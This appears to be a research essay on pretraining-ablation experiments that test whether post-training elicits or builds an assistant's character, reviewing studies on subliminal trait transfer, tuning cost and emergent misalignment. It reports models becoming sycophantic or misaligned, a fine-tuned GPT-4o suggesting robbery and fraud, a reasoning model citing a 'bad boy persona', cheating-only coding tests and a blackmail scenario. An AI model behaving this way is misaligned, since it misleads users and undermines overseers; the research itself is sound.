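Preference tuning needs responses worth comparing. A model that never saw dialogue may respond to a question about removing a wine stain with ten more questions, or with both halves of a conversation about something else. A judge has little reason to prefer one such response to another. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a cold start.

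*The Coverage Principle* (2025) offers a theory that post-training needs coverage to succeed, where coverage is the probability that a pretrained model places on high-quality responses. Pretraining loss can be a poor guide to coverage, so models from two arms that predict ordinary text equally well may differ greatly in how easily they can be tuned.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured the effect of starting probability by rewarding models only for producing one exact film quotation in full. Qwen2-7B, which already produced it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The two models differ in size, but Clay and colleagues also used fine-tuning to raise or lower the starting probability directly. Models with a raised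 probability learned the quotation quickly, and models with a probability near zero failed to learn it.

Once the reward gave partial credit for responses closer to the quotation, reinforcement learning could teach behaviour that the base model almost never produced. So if an arm fails to become an assistant under an all-or-nothing reward, the experimenters can conclude that it rarely produced good responses, but not that tuning is unable to build the character.

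There are three practical remedies for a cold start, and all of them add something to the experiment.

In a short format stage, the experimenters fine-tune every arm on a few hundred exchanges, such as repeating a sentence, sorting a list of words or adding two numbers. These mainly teach turn-taking, but they still teach the model that requests are followed by compliance, which is part of an assistant's character. They also add a little dialogue to the arm that was meant to have none.

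**Prompts written as prose.** A prompt can be the opening of a document, such as a household leaflet headed "Removing wine stains", so the model needs no dialogue format. But a leaflet or an encyclopedia entry implies a calm and well-informed author, and a letter to a friend would suggest someone else. Using several kinds of document makes it less likely that one genre determines the model's character.

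With DPO, the experimenters can train every arm on the same response pairs written by other models, so no arm has to write its own. The pairs carry the style of the models that wrote them. Because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, a model can reduce it while making both responses less likely. An arm that assigns both responses very low probability may therefore learn to rank them without learning to write either.

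When no fine-tuned starting model is available, Rafailov and colleagues suggest training the base model on the preferred responses before DPO. That works for ordinary development, but here it would teach every arm to imitate every aspect of the preferred responses, including any traits meant to stay untrained.

The best compromise is probably to give every arm the same format stage, followed by the same DPO on fixed pairs. The experimenters should measure the untrained traits before and after the format stage. The full-corpus model can already answer questions, so they can also tune it without that stage and see whether its character comes out the same.

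### Characters hidden in labels and judges

Choices between pairs of responses can pass a trait from the model that makes them to a model tuned on them. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B write five lists of numbers for each prompt. A second copy, told that it loved a certain animal, acted as the judge. For each prompt, the preferred response was the list whose probability rose most when the judge had that instruction, and the rejected response was the list whose probability rose least. The researchers then tuned the neutral copy with DPO on up to 30,000 of these pairs. Tuning raised its preference for the judge's animal, and tuning with the labels swapped lowered it. The effect was weak for pandas and clearer for cats and lions.

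Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own responses and a judge's scores. They tuned models of 1 and 1.7 billion parameters on responses made up only of numbers or invented syllables. To separate the effect of the judge's preference from the other effects of training, they ran each experiment twice from the same starting weights, with judges that preferred different animals. The preference carried over to the model in 17 of the 46 combinations they could test. The shifts were small, and in most of these cases the animal the model named hardly changed. But when the judges were made to prefer rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of that behavior appeared in the model's answers.

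Kim and Choi did not detect transfer when the judge came from a different model family. This makes transfer less of a concern for an ablation, because models trained from scratch on a new corpus are not closely related to the usual judges. However, a judge from a different family can still pass on preferences that are visible in the text, such as the preference for numbered lists that an earlier talkie model acquired from AI feedback.

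Ordinary preference data can also be made to carry a trait across families. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* is the source of a method that scores each pair by how much a description of the trait, s, favours the preferred response:

w = [log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)].

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applied it to a general public collection of 740,000 pairs, using a 1-billion-parameter model for scoring. DPO on 25,000 selected pairs made models more sycophantic, or more misaligned, than DPO on a random subset did, although nobody had written the selected pairs to teach sycophancy.

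Using one judge and one dataset for every arm doesn't cancel these effects. If the preference pairs favour flattery, they push every arm towards it and may hide a real difference in candour. They may also affect some arms more than others. In Kim and Choi's experiments, the same pair of animals could transfer to one model but not the other.

### Rewarding one trait and leaving the rest alone

If the experimenters want to reward patience without affecting candour, both responses in a pair should give the same recipe, in the same order and at about the same length, and differ only in whether the cook is patient or curt. If two different models write the responses, tuning on the pair also rewards every other way the models' responses differ.

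Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) generated such data with a program in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. In their invented world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk might follow a charter of rules that ignore price, or just choose the cheapest crew. For each training example, the program adjusted the prices until both motives led to the same choice, then inserted the details into one of 90 fixed templates, such as memos, tables and letters. The researchers kept another 10 templates for testing. A language model wrote the templates but not the individual examples, so its writing habits had little room to vary with the answer.

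The experimenters can also use the scoring method that finds flattering pairs to remove them. They would score every pair for candour and for flattery, much as they would to estimate k, and discard any pair that favours either. Even very small leanings add up over many pairs, so a smaller, cleaner tuning set is better than a large unchecked one. In the simple arithmetic of selection, 10,000 pairs that each carry 0.001 bits in favour of flattery supply 10 bits in total, enough to change the odds about a thousandfold.

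Discarding pairs that favour candour or flattery is safer than including equal numbers of each, because balanced evidence can teach a model to be inconsistent. In a similar test with the clerk, Baines and colleagues made 10% of the examples favour the charter, 10% favour the cheapest crew and the rest favour neither. This weakened whichever motive the model had learned earlier.

Two extra tuning runs would check the result. In one, the experimenters swap the labels, as Magistrali and colleagues did. If candour moves in the same direction under both labellings, the prompts or the wording caused the change, not the preference. In the other, they assign labels at random. Clay and colleagues found that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts can strengthen answers a model already favours, so a trait may become more pronounced even though nothing rewarded it.

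### How much tuning to give

A small amount of tuning data can override much more earlier text. Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples that fitted both motives. When the motives conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13%. The model described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

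This result fits selection quite well, even though it seems to suggest that pretraining doesn't matter. The other 8,028 examples contained no evidence about which motive was right, so all of it came from the 164. Going from 90% to 13% takes about 5.9 bits of evidence, or 0.04 bits from each of the 164 examples. The tuning data in an ablation therefore have to contain almost no evidence about the untrained traits, since such evidence in just 2% of the examples could decide the result.

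The effect also depended on the tuning method. In a smaller model, training on the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points over a control when the tuning used supervised examples, but by only 8 points when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Most of these results come from single runs, and the researchers added the charter to finished base models instead of pretraining on it.

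In March 2026, OpenAI reported a test of how well a planted difference lasts through much heavier tuning. It used a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its earlier reasoning models. After standard pretraining, OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI systems (roughly 340 million tokens) and a second copy on the same number of documents about badly behaved ones. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training, which could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the documents.

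On the multiple-choice questions that Tice and colleagues had written, the three models came out in the expected order, with the good documents best and the bad ones worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller again on questions without matching documents. The other tests were further from the documents:

- Seven tests used chat, including one built from real conversations that tend to draw out deception. The models trained on good and bad documents scored about the same on five of them. The good documents did better on a blackmail scenario, and the bad ones did better on a set of hard ethical trade-offs.
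- The agentic tests gave the model tasks to carry out, such as coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. Averaged over these, the three models did not differ significantly.

The amount of reinforcement learning affected scores on these distant tests more than the documents did. Scores improved on every chat test except blackmail as reinforcement learning continued, even though it rewarded only correct answers to technical questions.

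Models trained on either set of documents behaved at least as well in chat as the model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI alignment may have made the subject more salient, however the stories ended. But the third model had no extra text, so the comparison can't show whether the subject or the additional training was responsible. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the documents may have made the models better at noticing when they were being tested.

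These results conflict less than they seem to with studies in which pretraining differences survived tuning. On questions close to the documents, both OpenAI and Tice et al. found that the difference survived. On tests further from the documents, the evidence for survival comes mainly from Minder et al., whose early persona changed choices in moral dilemmas. They varied the share of safety examples in the tuning data from 0% to 60%, keeping the total fixed, and the models with early reflections kept their lead on values at every share. Resistance to jailbreaks, which the safety examples target directly, improved sharply with the first few per cent and then levelled off.

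Minder and colleagues planted their persona throughout pretraining, matched the tuning data to it and used no reinforcement learning. OpenAI added its documents late and used heavy reinforcement learning. Either the timing or the reinforcement learning could explain why only one effect reached distant tests. Timing may matter more, because the late arm of Minder and colleagues' study also failed to improve on the dilemmas, without any reinforcement learning. An ablation changes the corpus from the first token, so it more closely resembles their early arm, but nobody has shown that such a difference survives heavy reinforcement learning.

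Using only one amount of tuning data could therefore mislead in either direction. Experimenters should tune separate copies of every base model on, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs. Each copy should complete its own learning-rate schedule, because a checkpoint from the middle of a long run has not finished its schedule and so isn't comparable to the end of a short run. Based on the time Tice and colleagues needed for DPO, tuning 18 models of 1.7 billion parameters on all three amounts would take roughly 55 processor-hours, compared with 14,200 for pretraining them.

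If the arms differ after 1,000 preference pairs but are alike after 100,000, heavy tuning has replaced what the models learned in pretraining. If the gap widens as the number of pairs increases, tuning is amplifying a difference from pretraining. The group should then train the most heavily tuned models further with reinforcement learning on arithmetic alone, with no reward for manners or values, and measure the same traits again.

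## Measuring how much tuning was needed

Experimenters tune copies of each base model on different amounts of data to get a learning curve for each arm, which shows how a score such as patience rises with the number of preference pairs. It is hard to reduce these curves to a single measure of tuning effort because two reasonable measures can rank the same arms in opposite orders.

### Counting examples

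The obvious way to measure how much tuning was needed is to count the tuning examples an arm needs to reach a set score. The table gives invented patience scores for two arms.

| Pairs used in tuning | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Dialogue removed | 10% | 50% | 80% |

If we draw straight lines between the points on a logarithmic scale, the full-corpus arm reaches 60% after 1,000 pairs and the arm without dialogue after about 2,200. At a threshold of 75% the order reverses. The arm without dialogue reaches it after about 6,800 pairs, and the full-corpus arm doesn't reach it within 10,000. Experimenters should fix the threshold beforehand, using a pilot run on the full corpus. If an arm doesn't reach the threshold, they should record it as needing "more than 10,000" pairs instead of leaving it out.

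The area under the learning curve does not require a threshold. Over this range, it is equivalent to the curve's average height, which is 57.5% for the full corpus and 47.5% for the other arm. It uses every point, so a single noisy score affects it less, but it depends on which amounts of data the experimenters chose and does not show that the curves cross.

### Distance moved and adapter size

Effort can also mean how much the model had to change. One measure is the KL divergence from the starting model on held-out prompts, once each arm reaches the set score. If all arms go through a short format stage first, measuring from the end of that stage leaves out some changes unrelated to character.

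Another approach is to find the smallest adapter that lets the model reach the set score. An adapter is a small set of new parameters added to a frozen model. In LoRA, a common method, a weight matrix W becomes W + AB, where A and B are thin matrices, and training changes only A and B. The experimenters repeat the tuning with smaller and smaller adapters until the model no longer reaches the score.

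Tuning can require very few parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) built an adapter from fixed matrices and a small set of trainable parameters, which the layers can share. Reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% with 13 trainable parameters (26 bytes), and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% and 84% with adapters of those sizes, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on demonstrations makes the model store incidental details along with useful ones, whereas training on rewards isolates the useful ones. Adapter size is therefore a poor measure of how much tuning was needed unless every arm uses the same tuning method.

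Adapter size isn't interchangeable with the other measures either. In that run, the model wrote four answers to each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, so at one bit per answer the rewards could carry at most 90,000 bits. The adapter's 13 numbers, at 16 bits each, can store only 208 bits, or 26 bytes. The starting model had already been through instruction tuning, and its pretraining data may have included similar problems, so the result is no reason to expect that a base model could learn a trait such as patience from an adapter that small.

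A stricter kind of adapter would test more directly whether tuning constructs the assistant's dispositions. The forum post *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* describes splitting a model's weights into components and letting fine-tuning only rescale a few of them, which lets it strengthen, weaken or invert existing circuits but not add new ones. If the model in one arm could become a good assistant under that restriction, it would be hard to argue that tuning had built those dispositions from scratch.

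### The code length of the tuning data

Tuning data that a model already predicts well can teach it little. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a measure, which they explain with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the same base model, the same training procedure and the same questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends each answer in a code based on the model's current predictions, which costs few bits if the model expected that answer and many if it didn't. Both then train on the example before she sends the next. The total cost is

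code length = Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, model trained on the first i − 1 examples).

This is the training loss summed over the first pass through the data, so the experimenters can get it from their training logs.

Some of those bits describe noise that training can't help the model predict. To remove them, Donoway and colleagues subtract the number of bits needed to send the same number of new examples with the finished model. The remainder, called the excess description length (EDL), measures how much the model learned that helps it predict new examples. If the labels are random, EDL should be about zero however long the model trains, so a tuning run with randomly labelled pairs can check the measurement as well as the pairs.

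DPO makes the comparison between arms fairer than supervised fine-tuning does. At the first step, the model being tuned is identical to the reference model, so the DPO loss is exactly one bit per pair in every arm. With supervised examples, an arm that has never read dialogue starts with a higher loss because of the wording and layout of each response, regardless of character. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of an answer that matters, because learning a format causes rapid early improvement that can be mistaken for learning a skill.

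As an invented example, suppose the full-corpus arm's loss averages 0.5 bits per pair over 1,000 pairs and ends at 0.4 bits on new pairs. Its EDL is 500 − 400 = 100 bits. The arm without dialogue averages 0.7 bits and also ends at 0.4, so its EDL is 300 bits, meaning it had to learn three times as much to reach the same loss. But if it had ended at 0.6 bits, its EDL would also have been 100, although it had learned much less. A low EDL can mean that the model needed little tuning or that the tuning failed, and only the final loss distinguishes the two cases. EDL also changes with the learning rate and the order of the examples, so both have to be the same in every arm.

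### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues put data, adapters and prompts on one scale by treating each as a computer program. They define a task as a set of inputs, a rule for how often each occurs, and a way of scoring the outputs. The complexity of the task for a given model is the length of the shortest program that reaches a set score when it can use the model's weights:

C(task at score δ | model) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ with the model.

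A persona trait fits this definition if the inputs are requests for help and the score is how often readers judge the replies patient.

Nobody can compute this quantity exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell which of those would ever finish running. But any program that works sets an upper bound. If a 10-kilobyte program reaches the score, the complexity is at most 10 kilobytes.

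The researchers looked for short programs that contained either compressed training examples for fine-tuning the model, an adapter, or a compressed prompt. A program's length includes its Python script but not the standard libraries the script calls or the work of finding the program. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, small training sets at middle lengths, and adapters at the longest.

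The experiments used SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters and Olmo 3 with 7 billion and 32 billion, mostly at checkpoints from before midtraining. Untuned, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. On English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. Following checkable instructions, such as avoiding commas, took larger programs, and all the models needed slightly over 1.25 megabytes to reach their best scores.

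The shortest programs contain even less information about the task than their length suggests. In the methods that could have produced the 4,358-bit program, the Python script alone takes at least 2,832 bits. That leaves at most about 1,500 bits for examples or a prompt, roughly a couple of short sentences in plain text.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. With random weights, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 never scored above 1.1% on mathematics with any program they tried. After pretraining, it could reach 67.6%, but this required a program of about 600 kilobytes. Once the developers had tuned it, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little further difference. After pretraining, SmolLM3 needed a 6.2-gigabyte program to reach its best mathematics score, which shows that gaining the last few points can require a much larger program.

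The random model's failure isn't evidence against the construction account, because under that account, too, general language ability comes from pretraining. The drop after tuning fits the elicitation account well, but the developers' tuning data included the training material for both the mathematics and the instruction tests, which partly explains why a program adapting the tuned model had less left to do.

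The larger difficulty for an ablation is that an upper bound on program length can show that a task needs little tuning, but not that it needs a lot. If the best program found for the full-corpus arm is 10 kilobytes long and the best found for the arm without dialogue is 100 kilobytes, the second arm may still have a shorter program that nobody found. Vergara-Browne and colleagues faced this problem when they tried hard to shorten their programs by combining training examples with adapters. They failed, and could not tell whether they had reached the limit or used the wrong method. Experimenters should run the same search on every arm, then try each arm's best recipe on the others.

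Programs that contain training examples have a further drawback here, because their length depends on how well the model being tuned compresses those examples. If a model pretrained on the full corpus needs 2 bits per token of dialogue and a model pretrained without dialogue needs 3, the second model's program is about 50% longer even when both need the same examples. Researchers should therefore report the number of examples alongside the program length.

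### Eliciting a skill or teaching one

If tuning only brings out what a model already has, it should need far less information than teaching the model something new would. Donoway and others tested part of this idea in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025). Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The pattern held across several kinds of task and model.

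*Bits That Count* (2026) used EDL to directly compare eliciting an ability with teaching one, and found that eliciting took orders of magnitude less information to reach a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach much of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. The paper did not test character, but a pretraining ablation would apply the same logic to it.

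Chess is the main example of tuning that seems to build a new ability rather than select one the model already has. Marks and colleagues credit Donoway et al. (2025) with the finding that small models seem to learn hard chess puzzles from scratch. They contrast this with a finding by Guo et al. (2025) that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data. Tuning can evidently teach some new skills but not others. The chess result suggests that construction is possible, but it is little help in estimating how likely tuning is to construct an assistant's manners, because a small model has probably read very little high-level chess analysis but a great deal of text by patient people.

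No agreed number of bits separates elicitation from teaching, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to pick one. Experimenters could calibrate the scale by tuning each base model on two extra tasks, one that it certainly knows, such as answering in capital letters, and one that it cannot know, such as a cipher they have just invented. If a model needed 20 examples to answer in capitals, 50,000 to use the cipher and 300 to show patience, it would be reasonable to say that tuning had mostly elicited patience.

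The shape of the learning curve is a poorer guide, because both construction and selection can produce a slow start followed by a rapid rise. Donoway and colleagues show with a toy model that when a task has many separate parts, learning can speed up as the examples come close to covering them all. In the earlier arithmetic for selection, a persona with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 that gains 0.1 bits per pair would appear about 3% of the time after 50 pairs, 50% after 100 and 97% after 150.

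### When the ablated model is simply worse

An arm may need more tuning because it lost the helpful character, or because removing a large part of the corpus made it a worse language model. This ambiguity is the most serious problem with every measure in this section, because general ability strongly affects how much tuning a model needs. Morris and colleagues found that larger models need smaller adapters to get close to their best score, and that Qwen models need about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to do equally well. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 worked examples were enough to bring out substantial reasoning in a 32-billion-parameter model, but the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse, even though no persona had been removed from them.

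Those smaller models also improved at predicting held-out examples while their test scores stayed flat or fell. Code length and the number of examples needed to reach a threshold could therefore give conflicting results for the same arm, and this is most likely in a weak arm.

Researchers usually correct for this by also tuning every arm on a neutral skill that should not depend on the deleted character. The table shows the correction with invented numbers.

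| Examples needed | Full corpus | Persona removed | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona trait | 500 | 2,000 | 4 |
| Neutral skill | 500 | 1,000 | 2 |

The persona trait needed four times as much tuning, but the neutral skill also needed twice as much. The loss of the persona itself therefore doubled the tuning needed (4 / 2 = 2). On a logarithmic scale, this correction subtracts one doubling from two. Without it, the experimenters would have reported a fourfold increase instead of a twofold one, which matters when the selection hypothesis predicts only a modest rise.

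The calculation assumes that lost general ability multiplies the number of examples needed for the trait and the neutral skill by the same factor. It might instead add a fixed number, for instance if the model now needs 500 examples to learn to take turns before it can learn any task. Both assumptions predict 1,000 examples for the persona trait in the table, because the trait and the neutral skill both start at 500. If the trait had started at 2,000, doubling would predict 4,000 and a fixed addition would predict 2,500. A measured 4,000 would then mean no persona effect under the first assumption, but a persona effect of 1,500 examples under the second. Experimenters can largely avoid this problem by choosing a neutral skill that needs about as many examples as the trait after pretraining on the full corpus.

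The correction also assumes that the deleted text affected the neutral skill only through general ability. Summarising is a bad choice if the deleted pages contained many summaries, because the model would need extra tuning to make up for those missing examples, and the correction would hide part of the persona effect. Sorting words into alphabetical order may depend so little on general language ability that the tuning it needs hardly increases, and the correction then removes too little. Several neutral skills are better than one. If three of them needed 1.5, 2 and 2.6 times as much tuning, the persona-specific factor would lie somewhere between about 1.5 and 2.7, and the experimenters should report that range.

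The corrected factor cannot be calculated if either task never reaches its threshold in one arm. It is also noisy because it combines four measurements. If each varies independently by about 20% between runs, a corrected factor based on single runs varies by about 40%, so a factor of 2 would not be convincing without repeated runs.

The experimenters can also reduce the difference in ability before tuning begins. The arm with matched text removed should have lost about as much general ability as the arm without the persona, so it makes a better comparison than the full-corpus arm. They could also train a full-corpus model on few enough tokens, with its own complete learning-rate schedule, that it predicts ordinary text only as well as the model without the persona. If the model without the persona still needs twice as much tuning as this weaker model, general ability is a much less plausible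 explanation for the extra tuning.

### What a low cost leaves open

If a small amount of tuning is enough, most of what the assistant needed was already in the model. This supports elicitation in the broad sense, which includes selection, and counts against the idea that tuning builds dispositions while drawing little on pretraining. The amount of tuning can't show whether the model already had the assistant as one character or only as parts that were easy to combine.

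Picking one of 1,024 complete personas takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Setting ten separate habits, each either on or off, also takes 10 bits. If a tuning run needed 10 bits, that number alone would not show whether tuning had selected a patient, candid and cautious persona or switched on patience, candour and caution one at a time.

A character can need little tuning even if it never appeared in the corpus. For example, a one-sentence prompt is enough to get a capable model to play a beekeeper who speaks only in questions and distrusts Tuesdays. The training data presumably contains nothing by such a person, but the model has learned about bees, questions and distrust, and can combine them as the prompt describes. The helpful assistant might be a similar combination.

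Tuning for one trait and then another can help show whether the two are linked. Suppose a base model needs 400 preference pairs to become candid. The experimenters tune a fresh copy for patience, using pairs unrelated to candour, and then count how many more pairs it needs to become candid. If it still needs 400, the two traits are probably separate. If it needs only 50, tuning for patience had already moved it most of the way towards candour.

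Teaching a model patience might reduce the tuning needed to teach it candour even if tuning doesn't select a character, because patient answers tend to be longer and have more room for unwelcome facts. To rule this out, the experimenters would repeat the measurement on a model pretrained on a corpus in which patient speakers are evasive and impatient ones are candid. If teaching patience then increased the tuning needed for candour, the original reduction would have come from patience and candour belonging to the same speakers in the first corpus.

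## Measuring which character came out

Two experimental arms can need the same amount of tuning and still produce different characters, such as an assistant that tells a user their business plan is hopeless and one that praises it. The best way to detect this is to test traits the tuning did not train, because the rival accounts predict different results for them. Training a model on narrow bad behaviour and measuring how far it spreads is nearly as useful but harder to interpret. Further training on something harmless is the weakest test. Experimenters can also look inside the network, but it is easy to read too much into the findings.

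### Traits the tuning left out

Suppose the preference pairs reward only patience. The experimenters then test the assistant on 20 other traits, such as candour, thrift and modesty, and compare the results with how often each trait occurs alongside patience in each corpus. They measure this by having a language model label the traits of a sample of speakers. If 30% of all speakers are candid but 60% of patient speakers are, and tuning selects a whole persona, then tuning for patience should multiply the odds of candour by about 3.5. It should not affect thrift if patient speakers are no thriftier than the rest.

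The full pattern of changes is more convincing than any one trait. Suppose six corpora each pair patience with a different set of traits, and each corpus produces one assistant. The experimenters check which corpus best matches each assistant's 20 changes. There are 720 ways to pair six assistants with six corpora, so all six would match correctly by chance once in 720 times. Because every trait appears in every corpus, this test avoids the main weakness of Minder and colleagues' held-out citation test, in which the plain model could not have known the missing article's number.

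However, traits can spread for reasons unrelated to character. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on harmful answers from one combination of topic and task at a time. They used three topics, including medicine and finance, and four tasks: advice, tutoring, critique and summarising. The harm spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. A malicious character should write malicious summaries too. But summaries leave less room for malice, and prompts with more room for harm did produce more harmful answers. Experimenters should therefore test untrained traits on tasks absent from the tuning data, and use the same test prompts in every arm.

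Experimenters also have to compare arms that learned patience equally well. Mukherjee and colleagues found that trained and untrained domains fall near a shared line. When they fitted the line to all but one of their models and used it to predict the behaviour of the one left out, the predictions explained a median of 67% of the variation in unsafe answers and 94% of the variation in flattery. In an ablation, experimenters could fit such a line to runs of the full-corpus arm, tuned by different amounts, and check whether the other arms fall on it. An arm that stays on the line differs only in how well it learned the trained trait, while one that consistently departs from it has probably learned different associations.

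One departure wouldn't be enough evidence. For one pair of domains, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other models, even though nobody had designed OLMo to differ. Repeated runs of each arm would show how often such a departure happens by chance.

The tuning context may also matter. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) examines how the persona evoked by a training context, relative to the model's default persona, affects how far a learned behaviour spreads. If the experimenters use a system prompt during tuning, they should use the same one for every arm and test both with and without it.

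### Narrow training on bad answers

A second kind of test uses emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many unrelated ways. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user asked it for ten ways to get money quickly, its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect also occurred in models without safety training, so weakened refusal training can't fully explain it.

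OpenAI looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each responding to a fairly specific kind of text. It trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's base model, then looked for features that became more active after the bad training. One responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Its top examples included German airmen laughing about strafing a crowd, a schemer in fan fiction and a man selling a system for seducing women.

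Adding this feature's direction to the original model's activity made the model misbehave. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misbehaviour, almost completely for the one trained on insecure code but less so for the one trained on bad legal information. A reasoning model that OpenAI had rewarded for wrong answers occasionally wrote in its private reasoning that it had a "bad boy persona". This is good evidence that something models learned from the speech of bad people helps spread the misbehaviour.

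A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features that became less active. Of the ten features that best restored good behaviour, several were active on answers on question-and-answer pages or on people giving advice. The strongest feature was active on explanatory, consumer-advice writing on the web, and in chats it was most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Turning it back up brought misbehaviour below 1% in every misaligned model tested. But turning down the restoring features in the original model often caused little misbehaviour. OpenAI concludes that these features protect against bad behaviour, while the villainous features drive it.

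The arm without assistant-like text leaves out exactly the pages that those features respond to. If its model has no good substitute for the features, it should start behaving badly after fewer harmful examples than the full-corpus model. If it resists equally well, the protection came from either other text or tuning.

### A model that never read about villains

The more striking experiment would remove villains from the corpus, tune the model into an assistant and then train it on bad medical advice. If the usual misbehaviour comes from selecting a malicious character, this model should learn to give bad medical advice without expressing a desire to rule the world. The training might select the nearest remaining character who gives bad advice, such as a careless or ignorant one, and the model would then give unreliable advice about money and car repairs without being cruel. The judges would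 need to score carelessness and cruelty separately, since a single misalignment score would combine them.

Removing villains' speech from the corpus would be hard, as OpenAI's examples show. A filter aimed at fiction would miss the airmen, who come from wartime transcripts, and the seducer. The corpus also has to teach the model about harm, or the model may fail to misbehave simply because it lacks the knowledge to do so. One option is to keep villains' speech in the corpus but mask its loss, so that the model sees the speech as context but isn't trained to predict it.

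The closest evidence comes from Tice and colleagues, who fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. All four became broadly misaligned after each kind of training, and no pretraining corpus consistently protected against it. Even the model whose corpus had been filtered to remove talk of AI said, after the medical training, that men should make most decisions "in all aspects of life". Emergent misalignment evidently doesn't require pretraining on stories about evil machines. But the filter left human bigots and criminals in the corpus, so the experiment didn't test a model that had never read about villains.

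More surprisingly, extra stories about well-behaved AIs gave no protection. If fine-tuning selects among characters the model already learned, a better starting point only delays the change by some number of examples, and a full fine-tuning run may supply far more than that. Experimenters should therefore test each arm after, say, 10, 30, 100 and 300 bad examples, because the arms may differ early on and look the same by the end.

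Askin and colleagues varied how much bad behaviour a model saw in pretraining, although in an artificial language. Each task had two coherent answers, such as giving the last or the first item of a sequence, and the researchers labelled one aligned and the other misaligned. They pretrained small models on different mixtures of the two, tuned them to give the aligned answer in every domain, and then trained them on the misaligned answer in one domain. As the misaligned share of the pretraining data rose from 32.5% to 100%, the misaligned answer's spread to other domains roughly doubled on the hardest task, from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest task it stayed between 15% and 18%.

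So pretraining can affect how far the effects of later bad training spread, at least on tasks the model has learned poorly. But every mixture in that range included some misaligned answers, and the labels were arbitrary, so the models had learned two habits that weren't tied to any speakers.

The main challenge to the villain explanation comes from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Li, Dai and colleagues used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar each of 822 test prompts was to the bad training data. The fine-tuned model behaved worse on prompts that were more similar to that data, and the rank correlation between distance and misbehaviour averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The same bad content also caused much less misbehaviour when written as code than as advice.

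Li, Dai and colleagues then compared these fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. They reasoned that if bad training installed an evil persona, both kinds of model should misbehave on the same prompts. The fine-tuned models misbehaved more on prompts close to their training data, with an average correlation of −0.75 on an unfiltered set of prompts. The average for the instructed models was −0.08, and the researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona.

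The four correlations for the instructed models varied widely around their average, from −0.66 to +0.69. Still, the consistent pattern in the fine-tuned models is hard to reconcile with a single villain who appears on every prompt. It is compatible with a looser version of selection, in which the model plays a bad character on some prompts and its old self on others. Similarity to the training data may explain where the misbehaviour appears but not what kind of misbehaviour it is. The villain-free arm would help test this, because if similarity is the whole explanation, that arm should produce responses as cruel as the full-corpus arm's on prompts close to the training data.

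### Further training on something harmless

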